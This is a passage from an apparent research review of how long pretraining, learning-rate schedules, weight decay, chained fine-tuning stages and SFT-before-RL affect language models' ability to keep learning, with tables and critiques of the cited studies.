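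Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. At high enough learning rates, the models with the longest pretraining also did worse on the new task.

A developer can protect sensitive weights with a lower learning rate, which moves them less. In the 30-million model, the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate, however long pretraining had lasted. But a lower rate also limits how much the model can learn. The outcome therefore depends on how the best learning rate for the new task changes as pretraining gets longer:

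| Best learning rate for the new task | Performance on the new task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Eventually gets worse | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls slowly | Can keep improving | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls quickly | Keeps improving | Keeps improving |

When each checkpoint was fine-tuned at its best learning rate, longer pretraining eventually led to worse prediction of web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets. Performance on the new task eventually got worse for only two, both classification tasks. Forgetting was therefore the more common problem, even in experiments that pushed pretraining to an extreme.

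*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found a related kind of instability by slightly disturbing fine-tuning runs and measuring how much the resulting models differed. Longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable, both in versions of BERT, an older language model, and in OLMo on mathematics problems. The paper did not test whether the less stable models scored worse, so it supports the idea that sensitivity grows but does not show a loss of plasticity.

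### What the theory explains

Springer and colleagues also prove that catastrophic overtraining must occur under certain conditions in a simplified network with two linear layers. During pretraining, the network learns a set of features one at a time, starting with the strongest. The new task uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning can change the strength of a feature the network has already learned, but a feature still at zero stays at zero.

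Suppose that longer pretraining adds one more feature, with strength $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$ in pretraining and $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$ in the new task. After fine-tuning, the extra feature has changed the error on the original pretraining task by approximately

$$(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2 - (\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$$

The first term is the damage from changing the feature to its new strength, and the second is the benefit of having learned it in pretraining. The total is positive, meaning the damage exceeds the benefit, whenever the new task requires the feature at more than twice its original strength.

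A feature might have strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, it stays at 0 through fine-tuning and adds an error of 1 squared, or 1, on the pretraining task. If pretraining continues until the network learns the feature, fine-tuning then moves it from 1 to 3. This adds an error of 2 squared, or 4, so the extra pretraining makes the final network worse at the pretraining task.

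In the same example, however, having the feature helps the network on the new task. Without it, the network has an error of 3 squared, or 9, and with it, the network can reduce the error to zero. In this model, longer pretraining causes more forgetting but also makes the network better at learning the new task. The theorem therefore supports the forgetting part of catastrophic overtraining but does not explain why OLMo-1B followed instructions less well. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values reduces forgetting, but the network then learns less of the new task.

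### Token count or falling learning rate

By late in pretraining, a model has been trained on more tokens, and the learning rate has usually dropped. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the lower learning rate causes much of the difficulty in adapting late checkpoints.

Their argument concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then stay near that value. This limit is 5,000 at a learning rate of 0.0004 and 50,000 at 0.00004, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate lets the model reach regions where the loss is ten times as sharply curved. A fine-tuning step of a given size can then do more damage. Language models use more complicated optimizers, so these numbers are only a guide.

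Two open models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. In both, sensitivity to random noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3. The number of tokens alone can't easily explain this pattern, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

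A falling learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every model ended with a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues never lowered the rate during training, and their models still became worse at learning Vietnamese.

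Researchers also disagree about whether sharpness makes a model more or less plastic. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more plastic, because their internal features change more readily during fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues treat flatter regions of the loss as a sign of adaptability. Their one-billion-parameter models were two to three times as sharp when trained with a falling learning rate as with a constant one. At 2 trillion tokens, the constant-rate model was 1.5 points behind the best alternative after pretraining and 0.7 points ahead after SFT.

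The two groups measured different outcomes. The SFT score that Yano and colleagues used averages a test of instruction following with tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, so a model could score higher just by forgetting less. Rofin and colleagues did not report their models' performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task. So neither study shows whether sharper models are worse at learning new things or only worse at keeping old ones.

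Developers can also reduce the harm by changing how they fine-tune. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them once they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The models trained at lower learning rates had kept more of their general ability. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gentler transition, either shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss or mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the damage from longer pretraining, and the models still followed instructions well. Some of the apparent inflexibility of late checkpoints therefore comes from the sudden switch to new data.

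### Stronger weight decay

The studies above ask how plasticity changes as pretraining gets longer. Han and colleagues kept the length fixed and changed weight decay. After each gradient step, the AdamW optimizer also shrinks every weight $\theta$ by a small fraction of itself:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here $\theta'$ is the weight after the gradient step, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of a weight. A weight decay of 1.0 removes ten times as much.

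The researchers pretrained models with the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 designs using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of worked answers in subjects including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best performance after fine-tuning was higher than the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

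| Model | Pretraining tokens | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the most informative. The OLMo 2 models trained with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 finished pretraining with losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, and with average accuracies of 61%, 60% and 56% on five common-sense and science benchmarks. The model with the usual setting of 0.1 was therefore best on both measures before fine-tuning, but the other two did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks afterwards. Better performance before fine-tuning can't explain their advantage, so this is fairly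 strong evidence of a real difference in plasticity.

Learning rates don't seem to explain it either. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-token OLMo 2 models on two of the datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning weight decay. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay did better, both on average and with the best combination for each model. The benefit also appeared in a small alignment experiment. Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to 100 malicious prompts.

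The reasons for the benefit are less clear. With stronger weight decay, a linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal representations. The gap between loss on training text and loss on new text was also smaller, a sign of less overfitting. A weight decay of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes, which is surprising because low rank is a suspected cause of plasticity loss in the image classifiers. The two findings need not conflict, because the image-classifier studies measured the rank of a layer's outputs, while Han and colleagues measured the rank of weight matrices. Still, they suggest that a lower rank is not always a bad sign.

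These models had at most 4 billion parameters and 140 pretraining tokens per parameter. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether much larger models would benefit in the same way. The experiments show that choosing the settings with the lowest pretraining loss can leave a model less plastic before alignment training begins. They don't show that plasticity falls over time, because they compare different training settings rather than earlier and later checkpoints of one model.

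### How short an alignment stage is by comparison

Alignment stages use far less text than any of these pretraining runs. If the million or so SFT examples of Tülu 3 averaged 1,000 tokens and the developers trained on them twice, the stage would use 2 billion tokens. That is less than half the tokens in one language task of the Vietnamese experiment, and about one nine-hundredth of the 1.8 trillion tokens at the onset predicted by the law for a one-billion-parameter model. The safety tuning by Han and colleagues used at most 135 million tokens, from no more than 22,000 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, each used three times.

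If a token of alignment training reduced plasticity as much as a token of pretraining, ten stages of 2 billion tokens each would add up to only about 1% of the tokens it takes before a model starts becoming harder to adapt. The extra training length from a handful of SFT or preference-tuning stages should therefore have no measurable effect. Any clear loss of plasticity after a few such stages would need another cause, such as the kind of data, the loss function or the size of the weight changes.

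This inference is weak because tokens from different stages may not be equally harmful to adaptability. Alignment training often uses lower learning rates than pretraining, which should make each token less harmful. But it also repeats a narrow set of examples and may reward the model for a particular style of response, and either could make each token more harmful. None of the pretraining experiments measured that difference. RL can also be a much larger stage, which makes the comparison less reassuring. DeepSeek R1's RL took about 5% as many GPU hours as the pretraining of its base model.

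A base model's ability to learn may also start declining before alignment begins. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, while the law predicts the onset of this decline at about 10 trillion for a model with eight billion parameters. If the law holds at that size, which nobody has tested, Llama 3 8B was already past its onset when alignment began.

Token counts matter even less under Springer and colleagues' sensitivity account, in which the damage depends on how sensitive the weights are and how far fine-tuning moves them. A short stage with a high learning rate can move the weights further than a long stage with a low one. Springer and colleagues needed only 180,000 fine-tuning examples to reveal the difference between OLMo-1B checkpoints.

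## Four fine-tuning stages in a row, tested after each one

Token counts don't measure what a model learns from the tokens, so they are only limited evidence that a few short alignment stages do little harm. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small open models several times in a row and tested after each stage how well a copy could learn an unseen task. The copies did worse after every stage. This is the most direct evidence so far that added stages make a model harder to adapt, but it is much less clear that the number of stages is the cause.

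### The chain and its results

The main chain has four SFT stages: general instructions, mathematics, code and finally safety, where the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Each stage trains a LoRA adapter on top of the previous result. To test whether the effect comes from LoRA itself, the study also varies adapter size and includes a run that updates all the weights of a one-billion-parameter model.

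After each stage, Liu and colleagues run the model on a fixed set of 12,000 texts and record several properties of its hidden states, the internal vectors that represent the text. They then train a copy of the model on the unseen task with a small, fixed training budget. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Checkpoint | Score on the unseen task | Change | Effective rank | Token entropy | Overlap with earlier updates |
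|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 71.0 | | 0.74 | 4.34 | |
| After general SFT | 69.4 | −1.6 | 0.71 | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| After mathematics | 66.8 | −2.6 | 0.66 | 3.88 | 0.32 |
| After code | 64.9 | −1.9 | 0.63 | 3.74 | 0.39 |
| After safety | 60.7 | −4.2 | 0.58 | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| After a general refresh | 65.2 | +4.5 | 0.64 | 3.67 | 0.38 |

The effective ranks are below 1, so they must be fractions of some maximum rather than counts of directions. The score fell by 10.3 points over the four stages, and the safety stage accounts for about 40% of the drop.

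The last row shows the model after a refresh, which trained it on general data again following the safety stage. The refresh recovered 4.5 of the 10.3 lost points, so an added stage can make a model easier to adapt.

The refreshed model has a score of 65.2 and an effective rank of 0.64, close to the 64.9 and 0.63 measured before safety training, so the refresh may have mostly undone the safety stage. If the model also stopped refusing harmful requests, the developer would have gained very little, but the table has no column for refusals.

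### What else changed along the chain

Later checkpoints have been fine-tuned on more tokens in total, so Liu and colleagues control for total tokens in their statistical analysis. But if every stage uses the same number of tokens, the total rises by the same amount with each stage, and a regression on a single chain of stages can't separate the effects of total tokens and number of stages.

Longer stages seem to do more damage to later learning. When Liu and colleagues trained on more tokens per stage, the hidden states became more concentrated in a few directions. Gains on the stage's own task levelled off before the damage to later learning did, so a developer might avoid some of that damage by ending a stage when its target score stops improving.

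Safety training came last in this chain, so the larger drop after it could be due to its position. A fourth stage of mathematics might have caused as large a drop. Liu and colleagues also tried putting safety first, and tried preference tuning, but they report those results only in figures. The tables therefore cover chains of SFT, which is only part of a normal alignment pipeline.

Liu and colleagues also say little about the unseen task or how they score it, and their table gives only the scores after adaptation. Without the starting scores, readers can't tell whether the later checkpoints learned less or started with lower scores. A safety-tuned model might also refuse some of the new task's questions, which would lower its score even if it had learned the task well.

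The study lists ways to address many of these problems, including matched-token controls, different stage orders and adapters that do nothing. However, its table of robustness checks gives the expected interpretation of each check instead of the outcome, so the checks add less confidence than they might.

### Other models, and two tables that disagree

A second table gives scores for five models, each averaged over three random seeds. "Long reasoning" is training on long worked solutions.

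| Data | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.8 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Code | 63.0 | 64.7 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| Long reasoning | 60.4 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Safety | 58.9 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

The order is the same in all five models, with general data best and safety worst. General data leads mathematics by about 5 or 6 points in the three small models and 3 points in the two larger ones. Its lead over safety hardly shrinks, from 8–9 points to about 8. If the rows stand for the kind of fine-tuning each model had just received, this would suggest that safety training is harmful wherever it comes in the sequence, and that a larger model doesn't help much.

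The rows may instead stand for the kind of data in the new task. In that case, the table would show only that models score lower when they learn safety tasks, not how earlier safety training affects them. The caption's label for the scores, "dataset-level", doesn't show which reading is correct.

The two tables also give different scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second gives 71.2 for general data, 66.4 for mathematics, 67.1 for code and 63.1 for safety, while the corresponding scores in the chain are 69.4, 66.8, 64.9 and 60.7. Some of the difference could arise because the second table describes single stages trained directly from the base model. That can't explain the difference for general data, because general SFT is the first stage of the chain and also starts from the base model. It lowers the base score of 71.0 by 1.6 points in the chain but raises it by 0.2 in the second table.

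This unexplained difference of 1.8 points is larger than the drop after general SFT and almost as large as the drop after code. Neither table has error bars, so the individual drops of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.9 are too unreliable to compare with each other. The total drop of 10.3 points is much larger than the unexplained difference and is probably a real effect of this chain.

The changes in effective rank need error bars too. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated the same short LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. They recorded which internal features tended to be active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and compared the sets on a scale where 0 means identical. Fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, while runs that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Fine-tuning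 had a clear effect, but changing the seed alone typically made a difference more than half as large. Effective rank may be steadier than this measure, but a change of 0.03 in one chain is hard to interpret without knowing how much effective rank varies between reruns.

Three seeds are also rather few. A test based only on ranking can't produce a p-value below 0.1 when comparing two groups of three runs, even if the groups don't overlap, according to a formula given by Chen and colleagues.

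### Do the stages reuse the same directions?

Liu and colleagues suggest that successive stages keep changing the model in the same few directions. A LoRA update is low-rank, so it shifts the hidden states mainly along a small number of directions. If each stage uses similar directions, they account for a growing share of the variation between hidden states.

Their derivation uses the participation ratio, a close relative of effective rank:

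$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden states along direction $i$. With four directions of variance 1, the ratio is 4. If four stages each add 1 to the variance of the first direction, the variances become 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the ratio falls to 64/28, or about 2.3. If each stage instead adds 1 to a different direction, all four variances become 2 and the ratio stays at 4.

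If a new task depends on a direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$, the number of examples needed to learn the task is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$, so halving the variance roughly doubles the data required.

A falling rank doesn't by itself mean that learning becomes harder. In the example, the participation ratio falls even though three of the directions keep a variance of 1. By the second formula, a task that depends on one of those three needs no more data than before. The mechanism is still plausible because language models rescale their hidden states to a standard size between layers. If rescaling kept the total variance at 4, those three directions would drop to 0.5 each, and a task using them would need twice as many examples.

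The main evidence for reuse is the increase in the overlap column from 0.24 to 0.51. The first value is puzzling because the general stage had no earlier adapter to overlap with. The increase may also be partly due to how overlap is calculated. To discourage overlap, Liu and colleagues penalize a new adapter's similarity to all earlier ones combined. If they calculate the reported overlap in the same way, it will tend to grow as adapters accumulate. For example, an adapter that shares 15% of its directions with each of three unrelated earlier adapters overlaps by 45% with the three combined.

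*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports the overlap between the 16 strongest directions of separate fine-tuning updates. The overlap was 0.10 to 0.22 for runs on different data, and 0.34 to 0.51 for two runs of the same recipe on the small model SmolLM2. Liu and colleagues' value of 0.51 after safety training matches the top of that second range, as if the developer had repeated an earlier stage. It would be surprising for data as different as code and refusals to produce such similar updates, so accumulation may be the better explanation. But the comparison is loose, because Altaf's runs updated all the weights and started from the same model.

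Released models also provide evidence against simple reuse. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 chains of published checkpoints with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. It compared each SFT update with the RL or preference-tuning update that followed, looking at the part of each update that remixes directions already present in the base model's weights. Within that part, the two updates were nearly perpendicular. The later update slightly reversed the earlier one in six of the 12 comparisons and slightly continued it in three. In the other three, the relationship was no different from chance.

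This doesn't directly test Liu and colleagues' account, because two updates can be perpendicular and still lie within the same small set of directions, as north and east do on a flat map. These chains also switched from SFT to another method, while the Qwen2.5-1.5B chain used SFT throughout. Still, later stages in real pipelines don't seem to push the weights further in the direction that SFT moved them.

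### Replay, diversity and separate directions

Besides the refresh, Liu and colleagues tried three remedies. Replay mixes examples from other subjects into each stage. A diversity penalty discourages hidden states from concentrating in a few directions. Decorrelation pushes each new LoRA update away from the directions of earlier ones. They count a remedy as successful only if it reduces this concentration and keeps most of the gain on the stage's own task.

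Too much replay dilutes the new training, and a strong diversity penalty can prevent useful specialization. Decorrelation can force an update into directions less useful for the task, and its effect is hard to distinguish from that of giving the adapter more capacity.

A test of decorrelation on a larger model found little benefit, although it measured forgetting, not plasticity. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, with a separate adapter for each. The average overlap between adapters was only 0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalizing overlap reduced it to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, too small a difference to show a benefit across three runs. The model got more than half of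 these questions wrong even though the adapters shared almost no directions.

*KeepLoRA* (2026) contains more favourable evidence. It does measure plasticity, by comparing a model's accuracy on a task learned as part of a sequence with its accuracy when it learns that task alone. Ordinary LoRA lost more accuracy in the sequence than a method that confines each update to directions earlier training had left mostly free. The two methods performed about equally well on single tasks, so the new method's advantage wasn't simply that it learned better in general. Keeping updates apart may therefore help a model learn later tasks even if it does little to preserve earlier facts.

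### Effective rank as a warning sign

Liu and colleagues hope developers can use effective rank and similar measures to spot a loss of plasticity before the next stage begins. Across the five checkpoints from the base model to the end of safety training, effective rank has a correlation of 0.99 with the later score. But numbering the checkpoints from 0 to 4 gives a correlation of the same size, so almost any quantity that changes steadily from one checkpoint to the next would appear to predict the score.

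Effective rank fell by 0.05 in both the mathematics and safety stages, but the score fell by 2.6 points in the mathematics stage and 4.2 in the safety stage. Token entropy matches the score drops better, since it fell by 0.53 in the safety stage, more than twice as much as in any other. Perhaps the model's growing confidence matters more than the number of directions it uses, although four changes in one model are weak evidence.

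In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank on 15,000 web texts at checkpoints throughout the training of Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model that went through SFT, DPO and then RL with checkable answers. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RL.

Effective rank rose during Tülu's SFT, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it fell. Their stages used LoRA and data from one subject at a time, while Tülu's SFT used a broad data mixture and a larger model. Any of these differences, or the choice of texts, could explain the conflict. Whatever the explanation, SFT does not always lower effective rank, and a chain of different stages need not compress the hidden states further each time.

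A higher effective rank isn't always a good sign either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on two instruction datasets. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but the share of comparisons that models fine-tuned on one dataset won against those fine-tuned on the other fell from 14% to 9%. During pretraining, effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and finally fell again as the models got better at answering factual questions.

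Li and colleagues give some reason to worry about losing directions with little variance. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 97% to about 16%. Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference. The weaker directions clearly carry useful information, so losing them could hurt a later task that needs them.

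Qi and colleagues found that the rank of the weights barely changed in their released chains, but this is very weak evidence that the models are undamaged, let alone that they can still learn. Altaf found that a random weight change as large as a fine-tuning update also leaves the effective rank almost unchanged, even when it cuts a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%.

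In Tülu's RL stage, the fall in effective rank came with a narrower range of answers. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model did better than the DPO checkpoint on a set of competition mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. A model that rarely tries unusual solutions might have trouble with a later round of RL, which can only reward solutions the model produces. Some preference stages, by contrast, help the RL stage that follows.

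Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they did not train the Tülu checkpoints on a new task after each stage. The checkpoints are public, so another group could give each one the same small amount of training on an unseen task and see whether the scores rise and fall with effective rank. This would also extend Liu and colleagues' test to a sequence of stages that includes preference tuning and RL.

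## Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Developers usually run SFT before RL, sometimes with preference tuning in between, and commonly start the next stage from the SFT checkpoint with the best test scores. Several groups have tested this practice by running the same RL from different SFT checkpoints, and found that longer SFT can raise a model's scores before RL but lead to a worse model afterwards. The effect varies a lot between models, and one experiment with almost fully memorised data showed no harm.

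### Two epochs or thirty-two

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Runze Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, an open base model with four billion parameters, on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. They saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs (passes through the data). They kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay, so the checkpoints differed only in how long they had trained.

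Both checkpoints then went through the same RL on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models. GRPO sampled eight responses to each problem, gave each one a reward, and made those with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and the others less likely. The researchers tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests in other subjects, and gave the two sets of tests equal weight in an overall score.

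The 32-epoch model had a slightly higher overall score before RL (10.0 compared with 9.1) but a lower one afterward (14.9 compared with 17.0). Because it started with the higher score, this is fairly good evidence of lower plasticity.

The overall scores should be interpreted with caution because both models did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. After RL, the two-epoch model got 13.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Scores this low probably reflect how often the model put its answer in the form the grading program expected. But the mathematics scores alone show the same reversal. The two-epoch model rose from 10.8 to 20.0, and the 32-epoch model rose from 11.8 to 17.5.

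The learning rate is a more serious problem, because both models had the same RL settings and the 32-epoch model may have needed a different rate to do well. The results also have no error bars.

*EvoLM* (2025), the earlier project that produced the base model, found a similar pattern in a smaller model with one billion parameters. It fine-tuned this model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs, and RL helped less as the number of epochs grew. RL also helped less when the model trained for one epoch on more examples, from 50,000 up to 400,000, so repeating the data isn't the only cause. Some of the decline could be because SFT had already taught the model what RL would have taught it.

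Runze Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to use tools in τ-bench, a test in which the model helps a simulated customer. They trained it only on the retail tasks. After RL, the model with 32 epochs of SFT completed 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained model. The 32-epoch model did better on airline tasks, completing 19.9% compared with 16.1%. The overall scores differed by 1.3 points, less than the 2.1 points for EvoLM-4B. Long SFT therefore seems to have reduced what this model learned from RL on the retail tasks, without making it worse at everything else.

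### What the extra epochs changed

After 32 epochs, EvoLM-4B had nearly memorised its training examples. Its training loss was 0.002, compared with 0.111 after two epochs, and its token entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 would mean probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and an entropy of 0.024 would mean about 99.6% and 0.4%.

The extra confidence helped slightly when the model had one attempt at each problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it got 15.8% right, compared with 15.2% for the two-epoch model. With several attempts per problem, it solved 27.0% at least once, compared with 30.5% for the two-epoch model, so it could solve fewer problems even though it had become a little more reliable on those it could solve.

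During RL, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the two-epoch model, yet its weights moved less. AdamW divides its updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so a steady gradient of 10 moves a weight no further than a steady gradient of 1. If a gradient keeps flipping between 10 and −10, its average is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The 32-epoch model's gradients may therefore have pointed in inconsistent directions from one batch to the next. This is a guess, but it would fit Baveja and colleagues' finding that gradient noise matters for whether a network can keep learning.

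Long SFT had also moved a few weights very far from their base-model values. The changes from RL were tiny by comparison, so RL was unlikely to move those weights back.

### Repairing the checkpoint

Runze Liu and colleagues then tried to restore the 32-epoch model before RL, using the original base model as a reference. The first step averages the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{averaged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

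With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that SFT moved from 0.1 to 0.5 goes back to 0.3, so the model keeps half of each weight change from SFT.

In the second step, the researchers look for the neurons that make the model overconfident. They feed the same example responses to the base model and the 32-epoch model and pick the positions where the two models' token entropies differ most. Many of these are logical connectives, where a solution could go several ways, rather than calculations. At each position, they estimate how much each neuron adds to the score of the correct next token. For neurons that write directly to the model's running representation of the text, the estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by how well its output weights line up with that token. For the others, they use a gradient-based approximation.

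They take the 1% of neurons that contribute most at each position, combine these sets across all positions, and return those neurons to their base-model values. The repaired model then goes through the same RL as the others.

| Checkpoint | Overall score before RL | Overall score after RL | Gain | Mathematics score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 | 20.0 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 17.5 |
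| 32 epochs, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 |

Final scores are a better measure of the two models' plasticity than gains. The repaired model finished only half a point ahead of the two-epoch model, and slightly behind it in mathematics. Its gain from RL was about one and a half times as large, but the repair had first lowered its score by almost half, so much of the gain only restored what the repair had removed. On the ARC science questions, it rose from 2.6% before RL to 26.2% after, about what guessing would give, and that one test accounts for about a third of its 12.1-point gain.

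The comparison with the unrepaired 32-epoch model is much more convincing. The repaired model started 4.6 points behind and finished 2.6 points ahead, so the repair seems to have made RL more effective.

Most of that improvement came from averaging the weights. Averaging alone gave a score of 17.0 after RL, and resetting neurons added only 0.5. Even that small gain is doubtful, because resetting 1% or 2% of neurons per position helped but resetting 0.5% or 4% hurt. Developers who still have the base weights can therefore probably get most of the benefit from averaging alone, which is simple to do. They would also need to check which SFT behaviours survive, because averaging weakens everything the model learned in that stage, including any refusals.

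The repair helped less when the model had not been trained for too long. For the two-epoch checkpoint, it raised the overall score after RL from 17.0 to 17.6, but the mathematics score fell from 20.0 to 18.9.

### When every answer gets the same reward

Low entropy can also hurt RL in a simpler way. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same problem. If all of them are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to compare and the problem teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of $g$ attempts is wasted in this way is

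$$p^g + (1-p)^g$$

With eight attempts, about 17% of groups are wasted when $p$ is 0.2, half when $p$ is 0.083, and 85% when $p$ is 0.02.

Aphale and Liu (2026) used this reasoning in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* to explain why long SFT hurt one coding model but not another. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with different amounts of SFT on 5,000 programming problems, then with 400 steps of GRPO, using three random seeds throughout. The table gives each model's single-attempt success rate before RL and its highest pass@10 during RL.

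| SFT epochs | Qwen before RL | Qwen's best pass@10 | DeepSeek before RL | DeepSeek's best pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

With more SFT, Qwen performed better before RL but worse after it. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in most detail, the 5.8-epoch model's success rate fell to 2% by step 200, so most of its groups would have been wasted. DeepSeek's success rate was well above the 8.3% threshold from the start, and longer SFT did not harm it.

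The damage to Qwen looks much smaller in a second test, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20. Pass@10 after RL was 59.7% for the one-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model, a gap of 4.4 points instead of 32.5. RL also lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint in this test, by 1.7 to 14.8 points. Shorter SFT gave better results in both tests, but the effect is probably smaller than the first test suggests.

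An average success rate also doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. Suppose two models each succeed on 20% of their attempts at ten problems. One solves every problem a fifth of the time, so about 83% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. The other always solves the same two problems and never the other eight, so none of its groups contain both. The models have the same accuracy before RL, but only the first can learn anything from GRPO. A model that has become very confident is closer to the second.

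This may partly explain the EvoLM-4B result, but it can't easily explain why the 32-epoch model had larger gradients, because wasted groups should make gradients smaller. The two studies may have found different problems, with too little signal in one case and too much noise in the other.

Both problems concern RL, and an overconfident model isn't necessarily slow to learn from other kinds of training. SFT supplies the right answer, and its gradient is largest where the model gave the correct next token a very low probability. A model that never samples a solution can't discover it through RL but could quickly learn it from an example. Runze Liu and colleagues define plasticity as improvement from rewards in later RL, which is narrower than the definition used here. A checkpoint that does badly in their test might do well in a later round of SFT.

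*SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics for wireless communication. Results were noticeably worse when RL started from the final SFT checkpoint, so the developers switched to an earlier one. They attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the model's answers.

### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

RL takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to know in advance which SFT checkpoint will give the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and scored the models on seven mathematics benchmarks.

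With Llama 3 8B, higher scores after SFT tended to go with higher scores after RL, but SFT scores accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final scores (R-squared = 0.43).

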